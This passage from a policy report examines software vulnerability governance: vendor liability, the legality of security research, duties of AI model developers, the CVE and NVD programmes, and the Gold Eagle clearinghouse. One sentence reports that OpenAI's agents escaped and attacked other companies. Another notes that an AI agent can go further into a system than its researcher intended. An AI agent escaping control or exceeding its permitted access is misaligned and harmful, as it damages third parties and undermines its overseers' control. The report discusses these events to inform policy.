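Without liability, a vendor may have too little reason to prevent harm to its customers. Suppose that safer design would cost a vendor $k$ a year and save its customers $h$ a year in losses from attacks. If the vendor bears only a share $\lambda$ of those losses, for example through lost sales, the work pays for itself when

$$\lambda h > k$$

With $h$ at $6 million and $k$ at $2 million, the work is worthwhile for society, but the vendor profits only if it bears more than a third of the losses. Liability increases the vendor's share of the losses.

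AI strengthens this argument. A company can now search its own code much more cheaply, so it is more reasonable to hold it responsible for the flaws it missed. Strict liability also removes a reason not to look. A company may prefer not to know about a flaw if victims have to prove carelessness, but under strict liability it is responsible whether or not it knew.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. Courts may have to decide whether a flaw was discoverable if only a restricted model could have found it. A company that was refused access to Mythos Preview would have a good argument that the flaw was not discoverable.

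Critics can answer that every large program contains flaws, so strict liability amounts to making vendors insure their customers, which large vendors can afford more easily than small ones. If flaws are plentiful, fixing another hundred may hardly reduce attacks, and the vendor would pay for the harm anyway. But liability would still give vendors a reason to adopt measures that block many flaws at once (those with a large $h$ in the formula), such as using memory-safe languages or removing unused code.

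Liability could also make companies less open, because a victim's lawyer could use a public record of a flaw as evidence. A vendor might fix flaws quietly, leaving customers unaware that an update is urgent. The Cyber Resilience Act partly counters this. From December 2027, manufacturers must publish information about the flaws they fix. Under the Act, reporting an attack to the authorities also does not by itself increase a company's liability.

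Strict liability seems easiest to justify for injuries and private losses, the harms the directive covers. A patient can't inspect a device's code or negotiate its licence. The case is weaker for compensating large businesses, which can bargain over contracts, buy insurance and choose when to install patches. The directive has not yet produced evidence on whether liability makes software safer.

### When is security research legal?

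A researcher who downloads an open-source program and searches it for flaws on their own computer rarely breaks the law. But computer-crime laws generally forbid accessing somebody else's running system without permission, even if the researcher is testing it to help.

| Place | What protects good-faith research | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute it under the federal hacking law | The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing |
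| United Kingdom | The system owner's permission | The Computer Misuse Act 1990 was passed without a public-interest defence, though the government said in December 2025 that it was working on one |
| European Union | National laws in some countries, including Belgium and Portugal | No common EU defence, so the same test may be legal in one country and a crime in another |

Belgium and Portugal protect researchers only if they meet conditions such as reporting a flaw promptly and doing no more than is needed to prove it exists. An AI agent makes the second condition harder to meet, because the agent may go further into a system than the researcher intended.

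The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers, and it includes no exception for research. The 2022 policy should still protect honest researchers from federal charges, but a policy is easier to withdraw than a law.

These gaps will matter more as companies move from software that customers install to services that run on the companies' own machines. Companies can often fix these services faster, but outsiders can no longer test a copy on their own computers. They need the company's permission, which many companies give in a published disclosure policy. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have such a policy. In July, CISA and agencies in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands published advice on setting up disclosure programmes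 (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

China sets tighter limits on what researchers may do with their findings. Under rules in force since September 2021, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. Vendors must report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them.

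The EU's first deadline is shorter, but it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. China's rule applies whether or not there has been an attack, so the state can learn of many more flaws before a fix exists. It could use this information to warn users, but it could also pass it to its own hackers.

### What laws ask of model developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyber offence (the use of a model for attacks) as one of four risks they must always assess. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer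 must report it within two days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model at each step, the attack could therefore cause billions of dollars in damage and still fall outside that part of the definition.

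The law also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so it does not apply to smaller models, however well they can hack. Developers must report certain incidents within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If agents escaped and attacked other companies, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer would not have to report it on that ground alone, though it might have to for other reasons.

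At the federal level, the June executive order relies on cooperation. It requires officials to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government systems, then decides which models are "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

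Early access lets officials prepare, but it could delay defenders. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for 30 days while the government tested it, Glasswing's launch partners would have lost about a quarter of their head start. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, because a model that finds flaws is useful for spying as well as defence.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. The government evidently has other powers, since it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the same month.

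None of these measures limits how many vulnerability reports a model developer may send, or requires the developer to help fix the vulnerabilities. This is the problem maintainers complain about most, and it is left to developers' own policies.

### The CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database

The US government has always been the only funder of the CVE list, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 its contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the list, almost lapsed. CISA extended the contract at the last minute by 11 months, to March 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports.

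The CVE programme survived, and its workload kept growing. In mid-September 2026, a forecast put the year's total at 96,000 new records (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). The count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, wants other countries to share the cost and control of the CVE list. That would protect the list from a funding decision in Washington and give its foreign users more say. CISA argues that it should stay in charge, and that private owners would have conflicts of interest. The risk of such conflicts is a good argument against selling the programme to a company, but a weaker one against sharing it with other governments. The EU has its own vulnerability database, but it also relies on CVE numbers, so it could not easily replace the list.

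Congress has considered giving the programme a firmer legal basis through a proposal in June to write CISA's role into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

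A CVE record is most useful if a computer can read it. For example, a scanner can match a new record to a hospital's list of 5,000 pieces of software only if the record identifies the affected product in a standard form. The US standards institute NIST has traditionally added these identifiers and severity scores in its National Vulnerability Database.

In early 2024, NIST built up a backlog of thousands of unprocessed records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In 2025 it stopped giving priority to most flaws published before 2018. Submissions to the database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, before the surge of 2026, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, reports Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

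CISA published its own plan in September, calling for better records, wider participation and clearer governance. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, told Starks that nothing in the plan would solve the biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said the programme could already track many of the plan's proposed measures of success but does not publish the results.

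Finding more flaws helps users less if identifiers are missing, because a customer's scanner may never connect a vulnerability record to the product. This can happen even if the vendor publishes the record and a fix on the same day.

### CISA, Gold Eagle and unanswered reports

CISA, which also helps people who find vulnerabilities reach vendors, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its vulnerability response work, was also about to leave, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, October 2026).

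The June order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on protecting government systems and to expand services that use AI for defence. It also required CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order expanded a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists but provided no new money itself.

The order also created a clearinghouse to prevent organisations from duplicating each other's searches, to check their findings and to coordinate fixes. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (Hsiao, *White House bets on AI clearinghouse*, 2026). It cannot order companies to make the fixes. At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect secret reports (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity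 vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced Gold Eagle, a tool for spotting duplicate vulnerability reports and helping to check findings, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Removing duplicates could save maintainers time. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had overpromised, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

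Governments also support coordinators who step in when a vendor or maintainer doesn't answer. In the United States, CERT/CC does this with government funding. Every EU country must name a national response team to act as a go-between, and anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to one of these teams. Europe's capacity has therefore grown on paper, but the teams may handle manufacturers' mandatory reports before voluntary ones.

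By early November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. If Anthropic passed them all on, coordinators would have more than a thousand extra cases from one company. Coordinators can look for another contact, negotiate a publication date and warn users, but if a project has been abandoned, they still have to find somebody willing to write the fix.
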